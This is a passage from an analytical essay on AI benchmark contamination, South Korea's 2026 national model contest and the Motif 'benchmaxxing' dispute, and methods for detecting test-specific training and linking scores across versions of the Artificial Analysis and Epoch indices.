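The fairest test of whether secrecy affects scores would use questions that differ only in whether they are public. A maintainer would write 2,000 questions, split them at random, and publish one half on a recorded date. The maintainer would then run every major new model on both halves, using the same software and grader, and publish both scores. GSM1k made a similar comparison for school arithmetic, but at only one point in time. Testing several generations of models would show whether a gap opens after publication and keeps growing.

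The maintainer should also test some models trained before the publication date, measure any difference in difficulty between the halves, and subtract it from later results. For a model that scores 60% on both halves, with 1,000 questions in each, the standard error of the gap is √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4/1,000), or 2.2 percentage points. Testing one model could detect an advantage of about 4 points, and averaging over several models could detect a smaller one.

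In this invented example, each cell gives the public score followed by the private one:

| Model | Honest progress | Training on the public half | Training on both halves after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before publication | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Next generation | 60%, 60% | 66%, 60% | 66%, 66% |
| Following generation | 70%, 70% | 78%, 70% | 78%, 78% |

A growing gap between scores on the public and private halves, as in the middle column, would be good evidence that keeping questions secret prevents inflated scores. If the two scores stayed level, the maintainer would still need a third, unseen set of questions to tell real progress from a leak of the private half.

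The experiment would not detect targeted training, which would raise scores on both halves equally. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) show in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that using knowledge of the task during training distorts comparisons between models, though they do not regard it as malpractice.

The experiment would also test whether secrecy extends a test's useful life, which the saturation study could not determine. If the top models' scores bunched together on both halves at the same time, secrecy would not have extended it.

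Artificial Analysis could start with AA-Omniscience. In October it published a new sample matched to the private set, so it would only have to report each new model's scores on both. If the sample has 600 questions, as the previous one did, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of 2.2 points for a model that gets half the questions right. The difference between an open-weight model's gap and the leader's has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the data could show whether one had gained at least 6 or 7 points more than the other from public questions.

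The experiment would be much harder with the long tasks that now dominate the index. Splitting FrontierCode's 132 tasks in half would give a standard error of almost 9 points for a model that solves about half of them. Publishing half of AA-Briefcase's 91 tasks would leave about 45 for the private test.

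## Whether training for the test can be detected: South Korea's 2026 model selection

Comparing a model's scores on the public and private halves of a test won't show whether it was trained on imitations of the test questions. South Korea's government faced this problem in August 2026, while choosing which companies would continue developing a national AI model. Motif Technologies had the best score on the Intelligence Index, and it had used training data from a firm that finds models' weak spots on benchmarks and sells data to fix them. Rivals suspected Motif of benchmaxxing. The government eliminated Motif, though it gave a different reason.

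### Why the index leader came last

Four teams competed in the second round: SK Telecom, Upstage, LG AI Research and Motif. The Ministry of Science and ICT awarded up to 25 points for the Intelligence Index, 15 for a benchmark from the state-run National Information Society Agency (NIA), 35 for the judgement of ten outside experts and 25 for user ratings. According to Artificial Analysis, Motif 3 scored 47 on version 4.1.1 of the index, ahead of models from Upstage (37), SK Telecom (35) and LG (31).

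Motif nevertheless finished last with 65.8 points. SK Telecom had 70.6, Upstage 69.9 and LG 69.0, as reported by 장, 김 and 이 (2026), in *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례"*. The four-team averages in 서 (2026), *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, make it possible to work out how Motif compared with its rivals on each part:

| Part of the contest | Maximum | Motif | Average of the other three | Difference |
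|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 25 | 11.9 | 8.7 | +3.2 |
| NIA benchmark | 15 | 12.7 | 13.2 | −0.5 |
| Experts | 35 | 27.1 | 29.3 | −2.2 |
| Professional users | 15 | 8.4 | 11.2 | −2.8 |
| General public | 10 | 5.7 | 7.5 | −1.8 |
| **Total** | **100** | **65.8** | **69.8** | **−4.0** |

Motif lost more points with users than it gained on the index. The professional users were 49 heads of AI start-ups, and 185 members of the public also took part. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung praised Motif's benchmark results but said it had rated lower on usability, according to 정 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] 독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*.

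Motif at first accepted the result, but announced an appeal nine days later. It complained that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to 4 points in the contest, according to 김 (2026), *모티프, 독파모 탈락 이의신청…해외선 '벤치마크 무용론'*. In an opinion column, 이 (2026), *[시론] 모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*, argued that the smaller gap was a reasonable correction for the index's uncertainty.

The ministry seems to have made no correction and just multiplied every index score by 0.25, so that 16 index points became 4. *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은* (유, 2026) gives Motif's index score more precisely as 47.4. A quarter of that is 11.85, which rounds to the 11.9 points Motif received.

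The choice of scale did affect which team was eliminated, though. If the ministry had given the index leader all 25 points and the others a proportional share, Motif would have finished with about 79 points and LG with about 78, so LG would have been eliminated instead. Either rule is defensible if the organisers announce it beforehand. An employee of a rival company told 장 and colleagues' newspaper that all four teams had settled the criteria together over several meetings.

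### What AfterQuery supplied

The data firm was AfterQuery, a US company. People in the industry say it approached the contest's teams around the time of a machine-learning conference in South Korea in July, offering data and methods to raise scores on particular benchmarks. It later announced on LinkedIn that it had been Motif 3's "sole data partner". The announcement highlighted the model's high scores on four tests, as 서 (2026), in *[단독] '독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변…"에이전트 성능 위한 협업"*, reported. Two of them, τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench 2.1, were in the index at the time. A third, τ²-Bench Telecom, had been in an earlier version of the index, and the fourth was SWE-bench Verified.

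Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, said AfterQuery sells data for many kinds of agent task, and that a generally useful model needs such data. Lim argued that if the score had gone up by a point or two, it was because the model had become a better agent. Rivals replied that Motif should publish its scores from before and after it used the data. One person in the industry pointed out that SK Telecom had openly included its own data supplier in its consortium. 이 wrote in a column that Motif had bought data related to the index, that it denied any separate training to raise the score, and that nobody had confirmed any misconduct.

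High scores on these tests do not measure how much the data added. τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench 2.1 shared categories worth 58% of the index with two other tests. If they carried half of that weight, or 29%, Motif would have needed about 34 unearned points on each, a very large effect, to account for its whole 10-point lead over Upstage. AfterQuery's data may also have helped on other tests, either by imitating them or by making the model a better agent.

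Motif's preview version scored 44 in July, and its August model scored 47. This increase doesn't settle the question either, because Motif has not said which of the two used the data, and Artificial Analysis changed its judges and updated τ³-Banking in between.

### What a review of the answers can find

Before the ministry announced the result, Artificial Analysis explained its checks in an email to ZDNet Korea. It reviews models' answers, reasoning, records of what agents did, and the distribution of scores, looking for unusual changes and for signs that a developer has optimised for one test. It called using benchmarks to find and fix weaknesses a normal part of development. It did not say whether it had ever found overfitting or would remove a score if it did (김, 2026, *독파모 '벤치맥싱' 논란에 AAII 입장…"평가 방법론 지속 업데이트"*).

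On 18 August the ministry said that this analysis had found no proof of systematic memorisation or overfitting. Critics answered that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's outputs, which are not enough to establish what data its developer used. 서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*, reported both statements, which are compatible.

This kind of review detects memorisation better than it detects practice. If an agent opens the right file without searching for it, it may remember the task. But an agent that has practised on a thousand similar tasks will search sensibly and find the file, as any good agent would.

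A clean review is more reassuring if the review would usually have caught a model that had trained for the test. Suppose a review catches 80% of models that memorised the test but only 10% of those that trained on imitations of it, and never flags a model that did neither. After a clean review, someone who had thought memorisation 50% likely should lower that estimate to 0.2/(0.2 + 1), or 17%. Someone who had thought training on imitations 50% likely should lower that estimate only to 0.9/(0.9 + 1), or 47%. These percentages are invented, but the ministry's statement is much better evidence against memorisation than against the training on imitations that Motif's rivals suspected.

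### Marker strings and reworded questions

Other methods can look for memorisation more directly. A maintainer can put a "canary", a long random code that appears nowhere else, in every file of a benchmark. If a tester gives a model the beginning of the code and the model completes it, the model has almost certainly seen the code in training. If each character can take 16 values, the chance of guessing even eight characters is about one in 4.3 billion.

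A positive result doesn't prove that the model was trained on the questions, because somebody may have quoted the code on another web page. A negative result proves even less, because the developer may have removed the code and kept the questions, or the code may have appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to reproduce it. A data firm that writes its own imitations of the questions would also have no reason to include the code.

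Rewording can detect training on tests without a marker. The tester changes names, numbers or the order of the facts, keeps the difficulty the same, and checks whether the model still answers correctly. In a banking test, the tester could change the largest refund a clerk may approve. A model that has memorized the old limit will apply it to the new task.

The useful questions are those on which the two results differ. Suppose a model answers 400 questions in both forms. It gets 40 right only in the original wording and 16 right only in the new wording. The drop in accuracy is (40 − 16)/400, or 6 percentage points. Its standard error is approximately

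√(40 + 16)/400 = 0.019

or 1.9 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The new wording may be harder, however, and the tester should check this on models that cannot have seen the original questions.

Rewording the tasks is a poor way to detect targeted training. A model trained on banking tasks with hundreds of different refund limits will handle one more without difficulty. If AfterQuery supplied varied tasks, as Lim says, Motif 3 could pass this check even if its skill did not extend beyond banking.

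### A suspiciously good score

An analyst can also look for a test on which a model does much better than its other results predict. If models with similar results elsewhere average 50% on a coding test, with a standard deviation of 6 points, a score of 68% is three standard deviations above that average. That justifies a closer look, but it is weak evidence of gaming. Among 100 models with nine scores each, luck alone would produce about one score that far above its prediction. The developer may also have chosen to specialise in coding without training for the test.

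The method misses developers who prepare equally for every test, since no single score will stand out. It also misses preparation that every developer does, because it predicts a model's score from other models that have had the same preparation.

In the contest, Motif had the best score on the index and the worst on everything else. This is less suspicious than it looks, because the NIA benchmark hardly separated the teams. Motif got 85% of the benchmark's points and the winner, SK Telecom, got 89%. The benchmark also tested mathematics, knowledge, long texts, Korean, following instructions and two kinds of safety and reliability, so it was a poor check on whether Motif was good at agent tasks.

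The user ratings are more worrying for Motif. Heads of AI start-ups gave it 56% of the available points, while its rivals averaged 75%. Luck probably doesn't explain this gap of 2.8 points out of 15. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 3 points, the average of 49 ratings would have a standard error of 0.43 points.

Brand recognition is unlikely to fully explain the differences in user ratings. Users knew which company had made each model, and Motif wanted to know whether this had affected the ratings. LG and SK Telecom are household names in South Korea, but Upstage is a start-up like Motif, and the published totals imply that it received about 18 of the 25 user points, against 14.1 for Motif.

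The low ratings may have causes other than training for the test. A clumsy interface could have lowered them, since people use a model through a website or app. Language could also matter. According to 이, the index tests only English text, so a model can do well on its agent tasks and still disappoint Korean users. The ratings are good evidence that the index missed something users cared about, but they cannot establish why.

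### Before and after the data

Motif's rivals proposed publishing scores from before and after the use of AfterQuery's data, which would provide information that outsiders cannot get from the finished model. But if the "after" model had trained for longer, some of its gain would come from the extra training. For a fair comparison, Motif would have to train two copies from the same starting point, one with AfterQuery's data and one with an equal amount of other data. This could be expensive, and outsiders would have to trust Motif's account of how it trained them.

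The scores would also have to include tests that the data did not imitate. A gain of 20 points on τ³-Banking would prove that the data worked, but Lim and Motif's critics agree that such data raises scores. They disagree about what else improves. In this invented example, a developer has made the comparison properly:

| Test | Other data | Bought data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The banking benchmark | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
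| New banking tasks from different writers | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| New agent tasks in other industries | 35% | 41% | 6 points |

With 200 tasks in each row, the difference between two gains has a standard error of about 7 points if all the results are independent. The 14-point difference between the top and bottom rows is therefore barely large enough to be convincing, and the 5-point difference between the two banking rows could easily be due to chance.

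### Where improvement ends and gaming begins

A developer that finds its model is bad at banking tasks and trains it on more of them is doing ordinary work, even if it buys the training material. The developer's motive doesn't change that, since a company that cares only about its score may still produce a better model. A more useful test is whether the gain carries over to new tasks of the same kind. Any part of the gain that doesn't carry over is gaming, even if nobody broke a rule.

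Whether training counts mostly as improvement or mostly as gaming can depend on what the buyer needs the model to do. In the invented example, 15 of the 20 points carry over to new banking tasks, so a bank could reasonably call the training a success and treat the other 5 as inflation. But a maintainer who includes the banking test in an index as a measure of general agent ability is making a broader claim. Only 6 points carry over to other industries, so the other 14 mislead readers of the index.

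"Tasks of the same kind" therefore has to mean the tasks that the score is meant to represent. If test designers could define the kind as narrowly as they liked, almost any gain would carry over. Ahn Kwang-seop, an adjunct professor at Sejong University, takes the opposite view, that a good model scores well on any evaluation (quoted in 서, 2026, *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*). That standard is too strict for a specialised model but fair for one that a government wants to use for everything.

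Lim's defence may be right by this test. Lim claimed that the data made Motif 3 a better agent in general. If so, the model should also do well on agent tasks that AfterQuery did not imitate. Anyone with access to the four Korean models and a new set of such tasks could check this without seeing any training data.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose a different remedy, which is to train every model on the same practice material before comparing them. This makes it less important to find out which models had already been trained for the test. The ministry could do this if the teams handed over their models, though a model that had already had extensive training of this kind might keep some advantage.

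### The later versions as a check on Motif

AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA and Terminal-Bench 4.0 are suitable for detecting training for the test because they joined the rebuilt index after the ministry's evaluation. The best check would compare the exact models that the four teams entered in August, because Motif could have trained a newer model for the newer tests.

If Motif 3 lost its lead mainly on the new agent tests but stayed ahead on the unchanged tests, that would suggest its earlier advantage was partly specific to the old agent tests. A fall in its overall index score would be much weaker evidence, since harder tests lower every model's score and the new weights may favour a rival's strengths. If Motif 3 kept its lead on the new agent tests, memorisation of the old ones would be unlikely to explain the August result. Targeted training could still have helped, but most of its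 benefit would have carried over to the new tests.

A model can keep the same lead on a harder test even if the gap in scores narrows. Suppose Motif 3 had solved 60% of an old test and Upstage's model 45%. Motif's odds of success (60/40) would be 1.8 times Upstage's (45/55). On a harder test, scores of 30% and 19% would give the same ratio, although the gap would have narrowed from 15 points to 11. Scores of 21% and 19% would mean that most of the lead had gone. With only 66 tasks, as in Terminal-Bench 4.0, the standard error of the gap is about 7 points, so reliably distinguishing these two outcomes would require combining results from several new tests.

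Version 4.2, with its larger private share, came out just over two weeks after Motif's elimination. In an interview with 장 (2026), *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*, Artificial Analysis co-founder George Cameron denied that it was a response to the case. He said that the company had been increasing the private share for some time and applied the same method to every model. The timing of AA-Briefcase supports this, because Artificial Analysis launched it in June, before AfterQuery reportedly approached the Korean teams.

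### The appeal and the third round

In its appeal, Motif asked for detailed scores for every team, the reasons for the weights, and the experts' and users' criteria. The ministry had been reluctant to publish everything because low scores might stigmatise a company, but it released the scores on the evening of 27 August, the day Motif made its appeal public. Motif then questioned how the ministry had chosen the experts and what standards they had used.

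On 10 September a government agency told Motif that it had rejected the appeal. The notice reportedly gave no reasons, and the ministry promised to explain them separately (김, 2026, *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명*). Motif had already said it would not take part in the third round, whatever the outcome.

The other three teams are competing for two places, which the ministry plans to award early in 2027. Some of them want benchmarks to count for less than 40 points. An employee of one participating company warned that this would give more weight to expert opinions, whose criteria are even less clear. The objection is sensible because a company can at least rerun a public benchmark if it doubts the score.

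The ministry also plans to adjust the criteria as the technology changes, which one official called a "moving target" in 서 (2026), *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*. Tests that change are harder to prepare for, but changing the rules late can look like favouritism. The ministry could avoid this by fixing the weights and types of task in advance and keeping only the tasks themselves secret.

김 (2026), in *[단독] 독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토*, reported that in early November the ministry and the teams were discussing whether to hide company and model names from users. The ministry had previously rejected blind testing because users can identify a model through their prompts, according to 이 (2026), in *모티프 이의신청 결과 통보 임박, 독파모 최종전 영향 줄까*. The ministry could measure how often this happens by asking each user to guess which of the three companies made one of the models. Random guesses would be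 right about 33% of the time. With 185 users, more than about 40% correct would suggest that some of them had recognised the model.

Blind ratings would address the suspicion about brands but not the suspicion about bought data. To address the second, the ministry could have outside writers produce new agent tasks in Korean after the teams submit their models. Practice material from a firm like AfterQuery would then help a team only as far as the skills carried over to the new tasks.

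## Whether scores can be compared across versions of an index

Once South Korea's ministry changes its tests, subtracting a team's August score from its new one will no longer measure the team's progress. The same is true of any rebuilt index. Suppose a model scores 90, 80 and 40 on three equally weighted tests, for an index of 70. If the maintainer replaces the first test with a harder one, on which the model scores 15, the index falls to 45 even though the model hasn't changed.

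The ranking of the models can also change. A second model scores 75, 80 and 45 on the original tests, for an index of 66.7, about 3 points behind the first. If it scores 30 on the new test, its index falls only to 51.7, and it leads by almost 7 points. Adding the same number of points to every new index score cannot restore the original ranking, because the first model's index fell by 25 points and the second's by 15.

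### Three rankings in five days

A sudden drop, like the fall in the top score from 73 to 50 in January 2026, at least shows readers that something has changed. Resets are easier to miss over a longer period, and anyone who reads the index as a measure of progress could wrongly conclude that AI has got worse. An analyst who writes on Substack as datamager noticed that the top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 the following summer, while OpenAI moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6.

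GPT-6 Astra's ranking changed within days in September. OpenAI launched the model on 3 September, the last day of version 4.1.1. Willison quoted the launch article, in which Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 points, level with OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol and behind Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Version 4.2 came out the next day and put Astra second overall, according to 장. The changelog in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* dates version 4.3, on which Astra tied for first, to 7 September.

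| Date | Version | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Muse Spark 1.3 | Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 | Ahead of Astra | 0 points |
| 4 September | 4.2 | First | Second | Behind Astra | 4 points |
| 7 September | 4.3 | 53 | 53 | 48 | 6 points |

A customer who read about Astra on launch day learned that it was no better than the model it replaced. In the launch article, now dated 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports the tie for first place. Readers can find the original ranking only if they know that someone else quoted it.

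The new tests account for only part of the jump on 4 September. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 5 percentage points on GDP.pdf, which had a weight of 10%, so that test added 0.5 points to Astra's lead. A rating advantage of about 85 on AA-Briefcase added roughly 0.6 more. The other 3 points must have come from changes to the weights and grading of tests already in the index and from the removal of GPQA Diamond. Compared with the weights Artificial Analysis announced in June, version 4.2 cut the banking test from 14% of the index to 5% and GDPval-AA from 20% to 10%. Astra's rating on GDPval-AA was about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol's, so halving that test's weight helped Astra.

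Version 5 raised Astra's score from 53 on version 4.3 to 57 and lowered the open-weight model GLM-5.3's score from at least 42 to 32.

### Models without a new score

Readers could still compare old and new models if the maintainer ran all of them on each new version, but this is expensive. Globaia, a website that charts the growth of AI, used the Intelligence Index until November 2026 to show which developer had led since 2023. It then switched to Epoch AI's index because the Intelligence Index's maintainer had re-scored only the newest models for version 5.

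Raschka (2026) ran into the same gap in a gallery of 110 language models. Artificial Analysis had pages for 87 of them, but only 15 had a total score on version 5.0 in early November. Raschka showed the version 4.3.2 score next to the new one where both existed, marked missing scores as missing, and recorded the date of the data. This is honest, but a reader still cannot compare a model that has only the old score with one that has only the new one.

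### Putting two tests on one scale

*AI Measurement Science*, a book-length text from a Stanford laboratory, criticises leaderboards for offering "scores without scales". Exam boards have a long-established remedy in item response theory, which estimates a candidate's ability and a test's difficulty on the same scale. In the version that Epoch AI uses for AI benchmarks, the formula is

expected score = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

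Here C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is the slope, which determines how fast the score rises as ability grows. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The curve has the same shape as Arena's formula for votes, with a test in place of the opposing model.

In an invented example of how the formula links two tests, model P has a score only on the old test, model S only on the new one, and models Q and R on both.

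| Model | Old test | New test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | Not tested | 100 |
| Q | 73% | 27% | 110 |
| R | 88% | 50% | 120 |
| S | Not tested | 73% | 130 |

The scale needs a starting point, so let the old test have a difficulty of 100 and a slope of 0.1. Turning the formula round gives the ability that a score s implies:

C = D + ln(s/(1 − s))/a

Model P scored 50%, so its ability is 100. For Q, ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1, which puts its ability at 110, and the same calculation puts R's at 120. R scored 50% on the new test, so that test's difficulty must also be 120. Q is 10 points less able than R and scored 27% on the new test, which fits a slope of 0.1. Given the new test's difficulty and slope, S's score of 73% implies an ability of 130.

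S is therefore 30 points ahead of P, although the two never took the same test. The formula also predicts that S would score about 95% on the old test. Real scores never fit the formula this neatly, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the results at once.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI and researchers from Google DeepMind, which also funded the work, applied this method to about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that the method needs no new test runs because it combines existing results. The public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, now covers more than 50 benchmarks.

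The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model gets a score only if at least four of its results fall between 10% and 90% after rescaling. Results near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of ability, because a somewhat weaker or stronger model would get much the same result. Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can also differ in how much they reveal about ability. A model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

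The requirement leaves some models without scores. In *LLM Benchmarks*, Vyas compared several indices and could find Epoch AI scores for only 26 of the 39 models.

Each score comes with a 90% range. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro has a score of 154 and a range from 151.5 to 158.4. The two anchor models have no range because Epoch AI fixes their scores, so the other ranges describe a model's distance from the anchors. A range of 7 points hardly matters over a long period, since the best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. But a 7-point range is wide compared with the gaps between the top models, such as GPT-6 Astra's 2-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1.

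Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results come in, so an old model's score can shift even if nobody has retested it. It also says it may revisit the anchors. The index combines Epoch AI's own test runs with results from independent leaderboards and from developers, who may report only flattering results. Including results from sources that publish regardless of the outcome reduces this bias but does not remove it.

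### The Progress Index

Artificial Analysis launched its own linked index, the Progress Index v1, on the same day as version 5. The company describes the new index as tracking capability "on one continuous scale". It combines the company's evaluations using item response theory, so that readers can compare models released years apart. In Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, the charts over time now use the Progress Index, including those comparing countries, open-weight and commercial models, and the cost of reaching a given level of ability. The company still uses the Intelligence Index to rank the current leaders.

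A weighted average of hard, recent tests suits a buyer choosing between today's models, while a linked scale is better for measuring how fast the field is moving. Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, so differences in testers' settings should add less noise to its data than to Epoch AI's.

But Artificial Analysis has published much less about its method. Its descriptions give no anchor models, minimum number of tests or error ranges, so readers cannot tell whether a 2-point gap on the Progress Index is meaningful. The charts also show each model at its best-scoring effort setting. Older models often had no such settings, so part of the rise over time comes from letting models compute for longer.

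### One ability and enough shared models

Linking assumes that a single number describes what a model can do, an assumption Ho and colleagues call over-simplified. Suppose one model has an ability of 140 in mathematics and 120 in coding, and another has 130 in both. The first will appear 10 points ahead of the second if it is tested only on mathematics, and 10 points behind if it is tested only on coding.

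This matters when comparing old and new models because they have taken different kinds of tests. A model from 2024 was tested mostly on exam questions, while one from late 2026 was tested mostly on long agent tasks. Placing both on one scale assumes that a model's skill at exams predicts its skill at office projects. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, which helps readers who care about one of them, and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score.

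The second assumption is that enough models have scores on both the old and new tests. In the invented example, Q and R together determine the new test's difficulty and slope. With Q alone, many combinations of difficulty and slope would fit equally well. Real models also deviate from the formula. If a typical model does 5 scale points better or worse on one test than its score on the other predicts, a link through one model will be off by about 5 points. Linking through 25 models reduces the error to about 1 point if their deviations are independent. Models from the same developer, or models trained on each other's output, tend to deviate in the same direction, so adding more of them helps less.

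Old models are often too weak to form the link. A model with an ability of 100 would solve 0.7% of a test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. On 70 tasks, it would probably solve none, as would a model with an ability of 90. A maintainer therefore has to connect the two ends of the scale through a chain of models and tests in between, and the errors accumulate. If each link has an independent error of 2 points, a chain of ten has an error of about 6 points.

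### How gaming an old test spreads

The third assumption is that a test stays equally difficult. Maintainers can violate this assumption by changing the test. For example, Artificial Analysis raised the time limit for grading programs in SciCode from 60 seconds to 300, so that slow but correct programs would no longer fail. A statistician who treated results from before and after the change as coming from the same test would mistake the effect of the longer limit for progress.

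Contamination breaks the same assumption, but no one announces it. Suppose a model with a true ability of 120 takes four tests, each with a difficulty of 120 and a slope of 0.1. It scores 50% on three of them, as expected, but 75% on the fourth because its developer trained it on the answers. That result alone implies an ability of 131. Averaging the four implied abilities gives 122.75, almost 3 points too high. With eight tests, the error would be about 1.4 points. Epoch AI's minimum is four tests, so models with only four results are the easiest to overrate.

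Gaming does more damage when it affects the shared models, because it distorts the link between the tests. Suppose Q and R in the earlier example had memorised some of the old test. Without this, they would have scored 62% and 82%, not 73% and 88%, so their true abilities are 105 and 115. R scored 50% on the new test, so the new test's true difficulty is 115, but the calculation put it at 120. Every model that takes only the new test therefore gets 5 points too many. S, for example, has a true ability of 125 but a linked score of 130, even though its developer did nothing wrong.

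A linked index understates progress if the older models gamed their tests and the newer ones did not. METR, an independent evaluator, faced this question when it studied the pace of progress at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. On Anthropic's own variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Adding other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Globaia reports that METR considers the lower figure too low if the other developers' earlier models were more closely tuned to the benchmarks, and more accurate if Anthropic had simply been behind in 2025. Epoch AI also thinks that its index may understate how far open-weight models trail commercial ones, because the open-weight models may be more closely tuned to the benchmarks.

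A linked scale can rank models correctly but misstate the distances between them. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated models' abilities from 4,605 benchmark scores and used these estimates to track the price of AI at constant quality. It found that prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Leaving out the benchmarks with signs of contamination barely affected the ranking of the models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two rankings, but it changed the yearly price trend by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the original estimate. A stable ranking is therefore not enough to show that a scale can measure the speed of progress.

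### How examiners spot a question that has got easier

School exam boards face a version of this problem when they reuse questions. To compare this year's pupils with last year's, they repeat a small set of "anchor" questions whose difficulty they know. If earlier pupils have shared one of these questions, it becomes easier, and this year's pupils look better than they are.

The board can find such a question by comparing pupils who did equally well on all the other anchors. Suppose that last year 60% of pupils at a certain level answered the question correctly, and this year 75% of pupils at the same level did. With 1,000 pupils in each group, the standard error of the difference is

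√(0.60 × 0.40/1,000 + 0.75 × 0.25/1,000) = 0.021

or 2.1 percentage points, so a rise of 15 points is not luck. The board stops using that question as an anchor and recalculates the link from the others. A change in the syllabus could also have made the question easier, but the board doesn't need to know the reason, since the question is no longer a reliable anchor either way.

This works as long as most of the anchors stay secret. If pupils had seen all of them, the questions would all become easier at once, and the board could not tell whether they had leaked or that year's pupils were better.

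The method is harder to apply to AI because there are only a handful of leading models each season, rather than thousands of pupils. Developers also tend to prepare for the same well-known tests, so several anchors may become easier at once. Private tests that stay unchanged in the index are the best available check on this. Between version 4.3 and version 5, the best score rose from 59% to 67% on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0 and from 69% to 78% on the private AutomationBench-AA. The odds of success grew by a factor of 1.4 on the public test and 1.6 on the private one. These results show no sign that exposure made the public test easier, but they are weak evidence because they come from a single pair of tests with different slopes and different leading models.

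Another option is to use models as the anchors. An open-weight model never changes after release, and anyone can run it on a new test years later. It also cannot have memorised a test written after its training ended. Commercial models are less suitable because their developers eventually withdraw them.

### One analyst's replay

The analyst datamager built an index on this principle. It uses item response theory but keeps the scores of old models fixed, with OpenAI's o1 at 1200. It estimates each new benchmark's difficulty from models that already have a score. On this scale, GPT-4 Turbo scores 530 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 1900.

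To test the method, datamager replayed four periods of the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis no longer displays its old leaderboards, so the data came from copies in the Internet Archive. Adding new benchmarks did not change the old models' linked scores. In contrast, one version change moved Artificial Analysis' published scores by about 30% on average and by up to 50% for individual models. The post gives the average as "30% points", which could mean percent or percentage points. Percent is more likely, because January's fall from 73 to 50 was 32% of the score but only 23 points.

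The method keeps old scores fixed by design, so their perfect stability is weak evidence that scores can be compared across versions. A mistake in an early score would also remain, whereas Epoch AI's recalculation could correct it. There is stronger evidence from datamager, who measured some old models again with a new set of benchmarks and found that their scores stayed within 1%. But this is the work of one analyst, who had not released the code, and nobody else appears to have repeated it.

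### Rules for issuing versions

Linking can't make up for records that the maintainer didn't keep. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the dates of every version since January 2024 and, from version 2.1 onwards, lists what changed. Version 2.1 lasted one day, in August 2025, so a score from that week is hard to interpret without the list.

A changelog is more useful if each version's scores also stay public and unchanged, but Artificial Analysis usually replaces them. When it released version 4.1.1 in August, it updated all its published scores, which kept the current leaderboard consistent but removed the earlier one. Anyone who refers to an index score in a contract or government contest should therefore name the version and save a copy of its scores. In South Korea's contest, each index point counted for a quarter of a contest point, so a harder version would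 have reduced the index's influence on the result.

An index can change without getting a new version number. While version 4.0 was in use, Google retired the model that graded AA-Omniscience, and Artificial Analysis had to replace it. The company also reset the ratings on GDPval-AA. The changelog lists both changes under version 4.0, but two models with version 4.0 scores may have had different graders. The similar change of graders in August got its own version number, which is the better practice. With open-weight judges, a maintainer could keep the same grader indefinitely.

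AA-Briefcase poses a different problem because a model's rating depends on which other models have taken part. Artificial Analysis freezes the rating used in the index when it adds a model, which keeps the model's total stable. But Raschka points out that the rating on the model's page can still change, so the published component scores may no longer add up to the published total.

Re-scoring every old model would be the most complete solution, but re-scoring a smaller panel would give most of the benefit. Ten models, spread from weak to strong and from several developers, would be enough to show roughly how a new version stretches or compresses the scale. The panel should include open-weight models so that the maintainer can run the same ones for the next version.

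An overlap period would help with new models. For two or three months after a change, the maintainer would score each release on both versions. Four of the ten tests in version 4.3 stayed in version 5, so a new model would have needed to take only the six dropped tests to get a version 4.3 score as well. Readers could then see whether a model had moved up because it was better or because the tests had changed.

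Maintainers could also announce dates in advance. Forecasts of saturation make this easier. In the summer of 2026, datamager estimated that the best models would saturate Terminal-Bench 2.1 by about October and CritPt by early 2027, and suggested replacing any test that had less than six months left. Developers can prepare for a fixed date. Announcing the date but not the tests would mostly avoid this, though a maintainer would still need to make exceptions for serious grading errors.

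### How much the choice of day can matter

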